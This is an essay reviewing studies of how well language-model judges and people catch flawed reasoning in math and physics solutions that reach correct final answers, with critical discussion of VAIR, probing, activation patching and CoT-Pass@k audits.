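The MT-Bench study is the best-known comparison of GPT-4's judgments with people's. In it, 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose the better of two answers to many kinds of questions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, while they agreed with each other 81% of the time. When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. They found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

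But these votes recorded people's preferences, not whether they had noticed an error. Mathematics was only one of eight categories, so the poor results on it had little effect on the average. For some mathematics and reasoning questions, people could look at a reference solution that the default prompt did not give GPT-4.

Tyen and colleagues had at least three people check each solution in four of their five puzzle types. These annotators had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly about where the first mistake was. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was between 0.979 and 0.998, where 1 is perfect. The researchers contrast this with GPT-4's low scores, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because the annotators saw the right answer to each puzzle and were warned that a solution could reach it and still contain errors. GPT-4 was given three worked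 examples but no answer key. The study also has no accuracy score for people, because their majority verdict defined what counted as a mistake.

The puzzles were also unusually easy to check because Tyen and colleagues chose tasks with unambiguous mistakes. People agree much less about flaws behind correct answers in ordinary school mathematics, as Uesato and colleagues found.

ReaLMistake, by Kamoi and colleagues, has the best human comparison of the period. Experts caught between 82% and 96% of the errors in GPT-4's responses and almost never raised a false alarm. They caught so many more errors than GPT-4 did that the difference probably isn't due to the small sample, which was 35 responses for each combination of task and model. But the experts were faculty members and graduate students who had practiced the task, and labeling the benchmark took about six minutes per response, so the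 result doesn't show that people catch these errors easily.

The students who checked the planted errors for Doddapaneni and colleagues saw the original and damaged answers together, with the differences highlighted. They did not have to find the errors themselves, so they were not a comparison group. Stephan and colleagues remark that people may spot individual wrong steps more easily than models do, but they did not test any people.

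### The claims left untested

By the end of 2024, no one had tested the claim about small errors. A test would have needed to compare small and large errors of the same kind in otherwise identical solutions, and to let the judge report an error without having to lower the score.

The claim about correct final answers was also untested. Tyen and colleagues could have partly tested it by reporting GPT-4's results separately for flawed solutions with right answers. That would not have shown that the right answer caused GPT-4 to miss mistakes, because mistakes that leave the answer correct may be harder to find for other reasons. A proper test would put the same false step into solutions with right and wrong final answers.

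Kamoi and colleagues had tested the claim about people, but only for errors in general, not specifically for errors behind correct answers. None of these studies gave people and GPT-4 the same information and had them grade the same flaws in solutions with correct answers. A later experiment made that comparison with newer models.

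## Models and people grading the same kind of flawed solution

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had nine models and 195 people grade solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Their study is the most direct test of what researchers had observed in GPT-4, and it includes much newer models, such as GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. All nine are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

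The models and the people also solved problems themselves, so the researchers could compare how well each group solves with how well it grades. The researchers call this difference the production-evaluation gap. They expected people to find grading easier than solving, because psychologists have found that people are usually better at evaluating arguments than producing them.

### How the researchers damaged the solutions

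The dataset is called VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning", and contains 1,001 solutions. Sun and colleagues started from problems with sound solutions and damaged either the problem or the solution in one of four ways:

- Missing premises (258 items). They removed a fact from the question and left the solution alone, so the solution relies on a fact that nobody supplied.
- Shuffled reasoning (259 items). They put the steps in a random order.
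- Missing reasoning (228 items). They deleted a step that the argument needs.
- Circular reasoning (256 items). They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write a new solution that asserts the right answer in pompous academic language without deriving it.

The researchers checked every item by hand. Of the 1,001 items, 479 use grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and the other 522 use competition problems from the MATH benchmark.

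None of these methods deliberately adds a wrong calculation, so the study is mainly about missing, disordered and circular reasoning. It can't show whether judges overlook small errors such as a wrong sum. Sun and colleagues call the flaws trivial because they are easy to see, though some, such as steps in random order, are not small.

Two control sets of 861 solutions each show how the graders do when the reasoning and the answer are both right or both wrong. The first set contains sound solutions to the original problems, with right answers. The second contains solutions with bad reasoning and wrong answers, which Gemini 3 Flash wrote on request.

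Graders gave each solution a mark from 0 to 3. A mark counted as correct if a sound solution got a 3 or a flawed one got anything less. This rule measures only whether graders detected that a solution was flawed, so a grader that took a point off a flawed solution for the wrong reason still got credit.

Graders received instructions to mark strictly on the validity of the reasoning, along with six marked examples. In one example, the steps are out of order and the solution gets a 1. In another, the student invents a missing premise and gets a 0. No example has a missing step or a circular argument, although the marking scheme lists "logical leaps" among the faults that deserve a 1. The scheme's definition of a 3 is also loose, because it requires every part of the question to be "answered accurately and completely" but does not mention reasoning.

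### What the models and the people scored

Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems. On the controls, every model passed at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and flagged at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. The models did much worse when bad reasoning led to a right answer. Writing style probably doesn't explain the drop, because five of the models still flagged between 89% and nearly 100% of a smaller, style-matched set of solutions with wrong answers.

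| Grader | Flawed solutions with right answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o1 | 25.2% | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% | 0.71–0.74 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% | 0.72–0.75 |
| People | 74.5% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% | 0.85–0.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% | 0.87–0.90 |

The models' balanced accuracies are ranges because they are calculated with both the lowest and the highest pass rates for sound solutions among the nine models, 90.5% and 96.6%.

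When the models flagged a flaw, they usually gave a 0 or a 1. They could have given a 2 for flaws they judged too small for a heavy penalty, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this often, for 19.9% of the flawed solutions. The models caught most circular arguments, but many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing.

Sun and colleagues recruited the 195 people online in the United States and required them to have at least a high-school education. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions, using the same scale and examples as the models. They earned ten cents extra for each correct response and could use a calculator, but not AI.

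The human graders solved 80.8% of the problems, passed 83.1% of the sound solutions and flagged 80.3% of those with wrong answers. They flagged 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers, and close to 50% when the flaw was a missing step. Random marking would also flag about 75% of flawed solutions, since three of the four possible marks are below 3, but it would pass only a quarter of the sound ones, so the graders were clearly not guessing.

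The best model scored above the human average. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both caught more flaws than people did and raised fewer false alarms. Sun and colleagues emphasize that people outperformed most of the models, which is true of the share of flaws caught. GPT-5 missed nearly half of the flaws, while people missed about a quarter.

Even this comparison puts the models at somewhat of a disadvantage. People graded solutions to only 60 grade-school problems, in different versions, while about half of the flawed solutions the models graded were for competition problems, on which the models did worse. Sun and colleagues report the models' results for each benchmark, but not for the 60 problems that people saw. On those problems, the best models would probably outperform people by a wider margin, and some of the weaker models might do as well as people.

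The people in the study were members of the public who failed to solve about one in five grade-school problems. Mathematics teachers would presumably have done better. So the study does not confirm that people catch such flaws easily, or show how a model compares with an expert.

The production-evaluation gap measures how much worse a grader is at catching flaws than at solving problems. People look better on this measure than on the raw scores, with a gap of 6.3 percentage points (80.8% for solving and 74.5% for grading) compared with at least 11 points for Claude Fable 5. But someone who solved 60% of the problems and caught 60% of the flaws would have no gap and would still be a worse judge than Claude Fable 5. The gap is useful evidence that skill at solving does not guarantee skill at grading, but it is a poor guide to which grader to trust.

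### Jeff's trucks and cars

One of the circular solutions is to a problem about Jeff, who has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The question is how many trucks he has. If he has *t* trucks, he has 2*t* cars, so 3*t* = 60 and *t* = 20.

The VAIR solution does not include this calculation. It justifies the answer of 20 trucks with a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and the claim that 20 is the only whole number that completes the set of 60 when doubled to give the cars. It then uses a "Law of Categorical Consistency" to conclude that no other number is possible.

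GPT 6 Astra gave this solution full marks. It wrote that the student's explanation was equivalent to *t* + 2*t* = 60, solved the equation, checked that 20 and 40 add up to 60, and dismissed the invented principles as unnecessary but harmless. Sun and colleagues count this grading as a failure, partly because the student never wrote the equation.

That objection is only partly right. The solution states the condition in words, and 20 satisfies it, but the student doesn't explain how they found 20 or why no other number would work. Full marks were too generous because the instructions were to grade the reasoning, but a teacher might have taken off just one point since some reasoning is there.

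### Whether shuffled and omitted steps are errors

Other items in the dataset are more debatable. In one, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip and stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that he traveled 25 miles between stops. The researchers had deleted the step that subtracts 15 from 40. DeepSeek R1 noticed this, called the omission minor and gave full marks. The grading rules of the Open Proof Corpus, which allow a proof to skip a step that needs little reasoning, would support that verdict.

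In another, the question is how much of a 52-hour show Jake watched on Friday. The shuffled solution begins with 22 + 11 = 33 and 52 − 33 = 19, and only later explains where the 22 and 11 came from. Its calculations are all correct, and a reader can easily put them in order. GPT-5.4 described the order as "not ideal" and gave the solution a 3.

The case against GPT-5.4 is stronger than the case against DeepSeek R1, because the instructions included an example of a shuffled solution with a mark of 1. A judge should apply the marking scheme it receives, even if a mathematician may not care about the order of the lines. The instructions were vaguer about missing steps, and people flagged only about half of them. Some may have overlooked the gaps, while others may have noticed them and filled them in without objecting.

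Shuffled and missing steps make up nearly half of the dataset, so a judge's score depends heavily on whether it counts them as errors. Sun and colleagues also tested several open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The largest, Qwen3-235B, flagged every circular solution in one set of results and 73% of those with missing premises. It flagged only 50% of the shuffled solutions and 37.5% of those with a missing step.

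The problem would remain even without the debatable items. A solution that uses a fact absent from the question is clearly flawed, and the instructions included an example of this flaw. Three of the open models still passed between 27% and 37% of such solutions.

### Solving first and then confirming

Sun and colleagues attribute many of the failures to what they call answer confirmation bias. A judge works out the answer itself, finds the same answer in the solution, and then accepts steps it would otherwise reject. People may do something similar. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed earlier work on people who check AI output and suggest that these people may simply answer the question themselves if they know the answer.

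The researchers looked for this bias in the judges' chains of thought. They had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, record whether each judge solved the problem first or traced the student's steps. It also sorted the judges' responses to the flaw into three types: blind endorsement (missing the flaw completely), forced rationalization (noticing something odd and inventing a justification for it), and strict rejection (identifying the flaw and penalizing it).

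Judges often solved the problem first and then overlooked or excused the flaw. Forced rationalization largely disappeared when the final answer was wrong. This is consistent with a right answer making judges more lenient, but the classification has several weaknesses.

Haiku's instructions defined "solving first" as solving the problem, matching the answer and then glossing over the student's steps. A judge that solved the problem and then read the steps carefully fitted neither category. Part of the link between solving first and missing the flaw therefore comes from how the labels were defined.

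Haiku was also only moderately reliable. On 100 chains of thought that the researchers labeled themselves, its labels matched theirs for 73% of the workflows and 75% of the responses to the flaw. Cohen's kappa for the workflows, calculated from their counts, was about 0.45. Haiku seems to have mislabeled one of the published examples. It classified GPT-5.4's verdict on Jake's show as blind endorsement, although GPT-5.4 had written that the steps were scrambled.

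Not every failure begins with the judge solving the problem, either. Haiku classified GPT 6 Astra's verdict on the trucks and cars problem as step tracing followed by forced rationalization. When a premise is missing, a judge cannot solve the question as written, but it could still take the missing fact from the solution or recall the original problem, since both benchmarks are public.

### What linear probes found

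A chain of thought may not reflect a model's internal workings, and the developers of some closed models release only a summary of it. Sun and colleagues therefore examined the internal workings of four open-weight models (GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3). For these experiments, they used a shorter prompt, instructing the judge to answer "correct" or "incorrect" and to fail any solution with logical gaps even if its final answer was right.

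One method was the linear probe. As a model reads, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the reasoning is sound. Researchers choose the weights using solutions they already know to be sound or flawed. If the probe works on new solutions, the activations contain information about soundness in a simple form, although the model may not use it.

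Sun and colleagues trained a probe on sound solutions that GPT-oss-20B had passed and flawed solutions that it had flagged. The probe correctly classified about 89% of new solutions from these two groups, but fewer than half of the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B had passed.

The researchers conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of bad reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the judge's verdict instead of the soundness of the reasoning, since the two always matched in the training examples. Such a probe would fail on exactly the solutions the judge misgraded.

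The same ambiguity affects a second experiment, which applied probes at ten points in the judge's chain of thought. For flawed solutions that the judge passed, the probes' estimated probability that the reasoning was sound started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. The researchers suggest that the correct answer may have gradually outweighed signs of error in the judge's assessment. But probes that tracked how close the judge was to passing the solution would produce the same curve.

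To address this, Sun and colleagues also trained a probe on all three groups, including the flawed solutions that the judge had missed. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe's accuracy on the missed solutions stayed near chance. They infer that the model's activations for these solutions are not linearly separable from those for sound ones. Their breakdown by type of flaw is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. The table shows the share of flawed solutions that the judges flagged and the share that a probe trained on all three groups identified.

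| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B judge | GPT-oss-20B probe | Qwen3-235B judge | Qwen3-235B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 56.9% | 37.5% | 70.0% |

GPT-oss-20B flagged fewer than a quarter of the shuffled solutions, but the probe identified 84% of them from the model's activations, so it must have caught most of those the judge passed. This suggests that the model detected the disorder but passed the solutions anyway, as GPT-5.4 did with Jake's show. For solutions with missing premises, the probes did little or no better than the judges, so the models may not have detected the flaw at all.

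A probe's failure is weak evidence that information is absent, because the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot detect. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe recovered almost nothing about the answer a model was about to give to an addition problem. Three other kinds of probe, including one designed for numbers arranged in a circle, did much better with the same activations.

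### Replacing the answer inside the model

Probes can show only that activations correlate with verdicts. Sun and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the final answer influences the verdict. This method overwrites some of a model's activations with ones stored from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

*PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers store an activation from the Eiffel Tower run and insert it at the same place in the Colosseum run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that activation carried information about which city to name.

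Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a judge had passed and made a copy of each with the final answer increased by one. They recorded the judge's activations at the wrong answer in the copy and inserted them while the judge read the original. The table shows how often this changed the verdict from correct to incorrect.

| Model | Activations replaced in every layer | Activations replaced in one layer |
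|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 55.6% | 14.2% |

For Qwen3-235B, the flip rate was 40% to 46%, depending on the type of flaw. These results are good evidence that the final answer influences the verdict. Replacing the activations in every layer has much the same effect as editing the answer in the text, so the judges were effectively grading a solution with a wrong answer.

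The results do not show that a right answer had hidden the flaw. A solution with a wrong answer deserves to fail even if all its steps are sound, so a judge can reject it without noticing any other flaw. In one algebra problem, the researchers changed the first term of the answer from 21*a*⁵ to 22*a*⁵. GPT-oss-20B worked out the expression, found the wrong coefficient and failed the solution. In the published excerpt, the model does not object to the circular reasoning, but the researchers still list the verdict as a strict rejection.

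In many other cases, the wrong answer did not change the verdict. One problem asks how many hours firefighters need to raise $6,300 if they raise $2,100 in the first three. After the researchers changed the answer from 9, which is correct, to 10, GPT-oss-20B still wrote that the answer was correct and passed the solution. Sun and colleagues describe the right answer as causally necessary for these failures, which is too strong, because nearly half of the verdicts from Qwen3-4B and GPT-oss-20B stayed the same without it.

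If a correct answer hides a flaw, the effect depends on the answer and the flaw together, so changing the answer alone cannot isolate it. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves a related limit of activation patching for idealized cases, in which replacing one activation at a time cannot detect certain interactions. A better test would compare how much the answer matters in flawed solutions and in sound ones.

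A rival explanation for the flips comes from *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), which studied how four small models detect errors in simple sums, such as 5 + 8 = 16. The models relied heavily on components that check for surface-level matches between the numbers in a solution. This check took place in the middle layers, before higher layers had fully computed the sum. When the researchers fed activations from the higher layers back into lower ones, the models became much better at detecting errors.

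A judge that works this way could pass a VAIR solution because the solution's numbers are consistent, without confirming the answer. Adding one to the final answer would make it inconsistent with the steps, and the judge might reject the solution for that reason. This is a plausible explanation for some of the flips, especially in the smallest model, but it can't be the full explanation, because the judge in the algebra problem clearly did the calculation.

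These experiments are also uncertain evidence about closed models. The open models have the same weakness as the closed ones, but similar mistakes can have different causes. Flip rates were highest in the smallest model and lowest in the largest, so the effect might be weaker still in frontier models, but that is a guess based on only four models from two families. Only the companies that built GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 can run the same test on them, because it requires access to a model's activations.

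### Process reward models

Developers train process reward models to score each step, so one might expect them to do better. Sun and colleagues tested three of these models and another grading model, Jev. For the two that give numerical scores, a solution failed if any step scored below 0.5.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught the most flaws of the four. It flagged 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the flawed solutions with right answers, and it passed 79.3% of the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy on solutions with right answers was 0.74, about the same as GPT-5's, although it has only seven billion parameters. The lowest of the other three flagged 41.6% of the flawed solutions with right answers. As with the general-purpose judges, circular reasoning was the easiest to catch (74% to 91%) and a missing step was much harder (18% to 49%).

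Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that a model may give too little weight to earlier steps, and so fail to notice when a step is correct in itself but does not follow from them. The second is that automatic labels rate a step well if a model can still reach the right answer from it, which a strong model can often do by filling a gap or putting steps back in order. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test either.

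### Whether outcome-based training is the cause

Sun and colleagues interpret the bias as a symptom of how developers train reasoning models, largely by rewarding right answers. They acknowledge that they did not test the effect of training. All of their experiments use finished models, so they cannot separate the effect of the rewards from that of the rest of training.

Other researchers have trained models and measured how their judging changed, with mixed results. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three small Qwen models, one to solve mathematics problems and the other to judge its own solutions. They then had each copy judge solutions from a different model.

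| Model size | Accuracy before training | Change after training to solve | Change after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | +0.4 points | +16.7 points |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | −4.6 points | +5.9 points |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | +4.4 points | +5.0 points |

Training to solve problems made one model a worse judge, made another better and left the third almost unchanged. These results support the claim that such training does not reliably improve judging, but not that it generally makes judging worse. The test also defined a correct solution as one with the right answer, so a model that accepted bad reasoning behind a right answer would not have lost points, and training to judge would have rewarded it for doing so.

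*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares models trained with rewards in different subjects and has each judge its own work. Models that were better at solving problems tended to be better judges when they saw only the final answer (a correlation of 0.63) but worse judges when they saw the full reasoning (−0.53).

The details fit the theory less well. A model trained on several subjects at once became much worse at judging from the full reasoning, and its average score fell from 83.3 to 58.1. A model trained to use tools over many steps improved to 91.1, which suggests that the type of task matters as well as the reward. Training on mathematics slightly improved judgments of competition mathematics, from 91.8 to 93.8. Here too, the judge had to decide whether the answer was right, so the scores do not measure how well it would have caught flawed reasoning behind a correct answer.

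The VAIR scores are a reason for caution, because the newer models in the study generally caught many more flaws than the older ones. If all these models learned largely from rewards for right answers, that training may have slowed their large improvement in grading but did not prevent it. A direct test would train copies of the same model with different rewards and then have each copy grade the VAIR solutions. Sun and colleagues leave such an experiment to future work.

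## How the final answer steers the verdict on the steps

Sun and colleagues suggest that a judge grades the steps more leniently once it has confirmed the final answer. Two other studies from 2026 test this more directly. One edits the steps and the final answer independently in mathematics solutions. The other leaves physics solutions unchanged and alters the reference answer that the judge sees.

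### A metric that relies on a judge

The mathematics study concerns a measure called CoT-Pass@k, which builds on a simpler one, Pass@k. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem ends in the right answer. If a model makes *n* attempts and *c* of them are right, the estimate for that problem is

Pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all wrong.

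Researchers have used Pass@k to argue about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new reasoning. A model trained on rewards for right answers does better than its base model on a single attempt, but the base model often catches up when both get many attempts. Some researchers conclude that training only makes the model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* argues that base models reach many of those right answers through bad reasoning. It proposes CoT-Pass@k, which uses the same formula but counts an attempt in *c* only if a judge also approves the reasoning.

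Suppose a model makes four attempts and two are right. Only one of the six possible pairs contains both wrong attempts, so Pass@2 is 5/6, or 0.83. If the judge approves only one of the right attempts, three of the six pairs contain no approved attempt, so CoT-Pass@2 is 0.50.

On two years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@k for up to 1,024 attempts. This result depends on the accuracy of the judge, an eight-billion-parameter model that assessed each solution three times. The main evidence for its reliability is a set of manual checks on difficult problems. In one published example, the judge caught a solution's false assumption that a rhombus must be a square, even though the solution reached the right answer, 480. But the published cases only include errors that the judge found, so they provide little evidence of how many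 it misses.

### Damaging the steps and the answer separately

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) measured how often graders miss reasoning errors. They took 720 solutions with correct answers, written by two small Qwen3.5 models, and made four damaged copies of each. The problems came from AIME 2026 (in English, Portuguese and Turkish), a Turkish olympiad, and Portuguese school exams.

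A program made all four kinds of edit, so no language model influenced what the errors looked like. Each wrong number was close to the one it replaced, for example with two digits swapped. One kind of edit changed a single number near the middle of the reasoning. Another deleted the last quarter of the reasoning but kept the right answer at the end. The other two made the final answer wrong. One changed only the answer, and the other replaced that number everywhere it appeared in the solution.

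Each of the three judges graded every copy three times, and its majority verdict counted. The judges were R1-distill, which CoT-Pass@k originally used, and two larger, newer models, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6. The examples in the table are invented, and the percentages are the shares of solutions each judge accepted.

| Version | Example | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
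| Unedited | 12 × 7 = 84. 84 + 16 = 100. Answer: 100. | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong number in the middle | 12 × 7 = 85. 84 + 16 = 100. Answer: 100. | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter missing | 12 × 7 = 84. Answer: 100. | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong final answer only | 12 × 7 = 84. 84 + 16 = 100. Answer: 101. | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer throughout | 12 × 7 = 84. 84 + 16 = 101. Answer: 101. | 25% | 54% | 62% |

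Putting a wrong number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference to any judge, although the prompt had told them to look for errors even when the final answer was correct. If the edited copies are counted as flawed and the unedited ones as sound, all three judges have a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, which is chance. But changing the final answer lowered V4-Flash's acceptance rate by 75 points and Qwen3.6's by 64.

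The edit in the middle is a very mild error, though. The later steps may still use the original number, which would make the edit look like a typo. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand how often this happened. The solutions were also long, typically between 12,000 and 24,000 tokens on four of the five problem sets, and even a careful human reader might miss one wrong digit in so much text, or notice it and not care. The judges also missed these errors in the much shorter solutions to the Portuguese exams, so length doesn't fully explain the result. Still, the result is stronger evidence that judges overlook isolated slips than that they overlook bad arguments.

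The missing quarter is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Models that write long solutions often find the answer early and spend the rest rechecking it, so some shortened solutions may have lost nothing essential.

### Agreement between the steps and the answer

The last two rows of the table help to explain what the judges respond to. When only the final answer changes, the solution contradicts itself, and a judge can notice this without checking any mathematics. When the wrong number appears throughout, the solution no longer contradicts itself but contains more false statements. A judge that checked every step would reject both versions, but V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted the second more often, by 6.5 and 20 points respectively. Part of their apparent skill at rejecting wrong answers must therefore come from noticing that the answer doesn't match the steps.

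Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges' verdicts depend mainly on whether the steps agree with the answer. I think their figures support a weaker claim. Restoring agreement recovered only 6.5 of the 75 points that V4-Flash had lost and 20 of the 64 that Qwen3.6 had lost. Both judges still rejected many solutions whose steps and answer agreed. The judges may have computed the right answer themselves or detected that the replacement had made a calculation incorrect.

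Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of these consistent copies when the wrong answer was within 1% of the right answer, but only 26% when it was more than double the right answer. This suggests that the judge often had a rough estimate of the right answer.

R1-distill behaved differently. It accepted 71% of the solutions whose final answer contradicted their steps, so it was barely checking for contradictions. When the contradiction was removed, its acceptance rate fell to 62% instead of rising, perhaps because the change could not help much and the extra false statements gave it more errors to reject. This explanation is a guess, since the researchers did not examine the model's reasoning. R1-distill was also less consistent. Among the unedited solutions on which it gave three verdicts, the verdicts conflicted on 22%, compared with 7% for V4-Flash and 2% for Qwen3.6.

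### What happened to CoT-Pass@k

If a judge approves nearly every solution with a right answer, CoT-Pass@k will be nearly the same as Pass@k. Taşaltı and colleagues compared the two measures over 64 attempts, with Qwen3.6 as the judge. At *k* = 64, the gap between them is the share of problems that a model answered correctly at least once but never with reasoning that the judge approved.

The gap averaged 19.7 percentage points for models from the older Qwen2.5 family and 4.1 for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, so requiring the judge's approval changes the newer models' results very little. One of the newer models had a gap of zero on all four problem sets in the comparison.

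The gap may be shrinking because the judge misses flaws in newer models' reasoning, or because newer models make fewer serious ones. The judge does detect some flaws. It approved 94.8% of the newer models' right-answer solutions but only 61.6% of the older models', and since those answers were right, it must have rejected the rest because of something in the reasoning. But errors like the square rhombus are much easier to detect than one altered digit. Nobody labeled these solutions by hand, so it is unclear how much of the shrinking gap reflects better reasoning.

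The formula also accounts for part of the change, because newer models often solve a problem dozens of times in 64 attempts, and a single approved solution is enough for full credit. But even on problems that a model solved only once or twice, the judge approved 66% of the newer models' solutions, compared with 23% of the older models'.

Even the remaining gap can be misleading, because a judge may run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict. When Gemma 4 judged four of the newer models, the average gap was 5.7 points, compared with 1.4 when Qwen3.6 judged the same solutions. Counting Gemma's unfinished judgments as approvals would remove 92.7% of its gap, so a reader who saw only the 5.7 could easily mistake a shortage of tokens for bad reasoning. The 92.7% is an upper limit, because some of those judgments might have ended in rejection.

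The audit used no flagship model as a judge. In the study by Sun and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught far more flaws than older models, and they might catch a wrong number that V4-Flash misses. All the edited solutions came from one family of models, so the judges graded only one style of reasoning.

### Natural errors in physics solutions

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) used no artificial errors in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps, for a total of 237 solutions. For each solution, they recorded whether the final answer was right and, separately, which step first stated something false.

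Their definition counts a false statement as an error even if the solution later corrects it or never uses it. It doesn't count omitted derivations, plausible but unsupported statements, or abandoned approaches that contain no false claim. Most of the missing steps that make up much of the VAIR dataset would therefore not count as errors.

Physicists labeled 174 of the 237 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 independently labeled all 237 through several rounds of debate. On the solutions that both sides labeled, they agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the answer was right and 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

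The final labels divide the solutions into 130 with a right answer and no error, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer and an error. So about 16% of the right answers came with a false step. That figure is uncertain, partly because the author personally decided the labels for 16 of the 24. The labelers could also see the reference answers. If a right answer makes people less careful, as it may with models, the labelers could have missed some errors in the solutions labeled sound. GPT-5.5 also helped label solutions it had written.

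Most of the 24 errors did little harm to the argument:

| Role of the error | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired later, or part of an abandoned attempt | 8 | The solution gives a quantity the value one, then calculates it correctly before using it. |
| Side remark | 7 | The solution misdescribes the phase of a wave when the question asks only for its amplitude. |
| Wrong calculation that leaves the answer unchanged | 7 | The same mistaken factor, either 1 or −1, appears twice and cancels. |
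| Failure of the main argument | 2 | The solution gives a reason that concerns the wrong quantity. |

In one of the last two cases, part of the question was whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different property from frequency. The answer was still right because the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency. In the other case, the model had to count how many values in a series lie below 14. It wrongly argued that the values above zero come in identical pairs. The two supposedly identical values are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

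### What the reference answer adds

Eight models, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, judged the solutions. In one condition they saw only the question and the solution. In another they also saw the reference answer, with a statement that it was known to be correct and a warning that a solution with a false step can still reach the right answer. The table shows the averages. The averages for the two kinds of flawed solution are approximate, calculated from other averages in the paper.

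| Measure | No reference answer | Trusted reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Sound solutions passed | 66% | 76% |
| Wrong-answer solutions flagged | about 65% | about 95% |
| Correct-answer flaws flagged | about 52% | about 44% |
| First false step named exactly | 26% | 38% |

Giving judges the reference answer raised their balanced accuracy by 0.16, but nearly all the gain in catching flawed solutions came from those with wrong answers, where sensitivity rose by 0.299. For flawed solutions with correct answers, sensitivity changed by −0.083, with a 95% interval from −0.196 to +0.030. Because this interval includes zero, the study doesn't establish that the reference answer made judges worse at finding these flaws, but there is no sign that it made them better. The difference between the two groups was in the same direction for all eight judges.

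A program that flagged a solution whenever its final answer differed from the reference answer, without checking the reasoning, would have done better than the average judge. It would have caught all 83 flawed solutions with wrong answers and none of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, for a sensitivity of 83/107, or 0.776. It would also have passed all 130 sound solutions, giving it a balanced accuracy of 0.888. The judges averaged 0.796 when given the same reference answers.

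Giving judges the reference answer also hid differences between them. Without it, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 0.528, barely better than chance, while Claude Fable 5 scored 0.844. With it, they caught 96% and 99% of the wrong-answer solutions, respectively. Someone who tested only on such solutions, with reference answers supplied, might conclude that the two models are almost equally good at checking physics.

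The 154 solutions with right answers give a better idea of how well the judges read the steps. On these, balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the reference answer and 0.597 with it. When the reference showed that the answer was right, the judges raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer flaws.

Asking judges to commit to a verdict first did not remove this effect. Yeadon and colleagues showed each judge its earlier verdict, revealed the reference answer and let it change its verdict. The judges newly flagged 94% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18% of the flawed solutions with correct answers. Compared with a control in which they reconsidered without seeing the answer, judges withdrew an additional 41% of their mistaken flags on sound solutions, but also an additional 19% of their correct flags on flawed solutions with correct answers.

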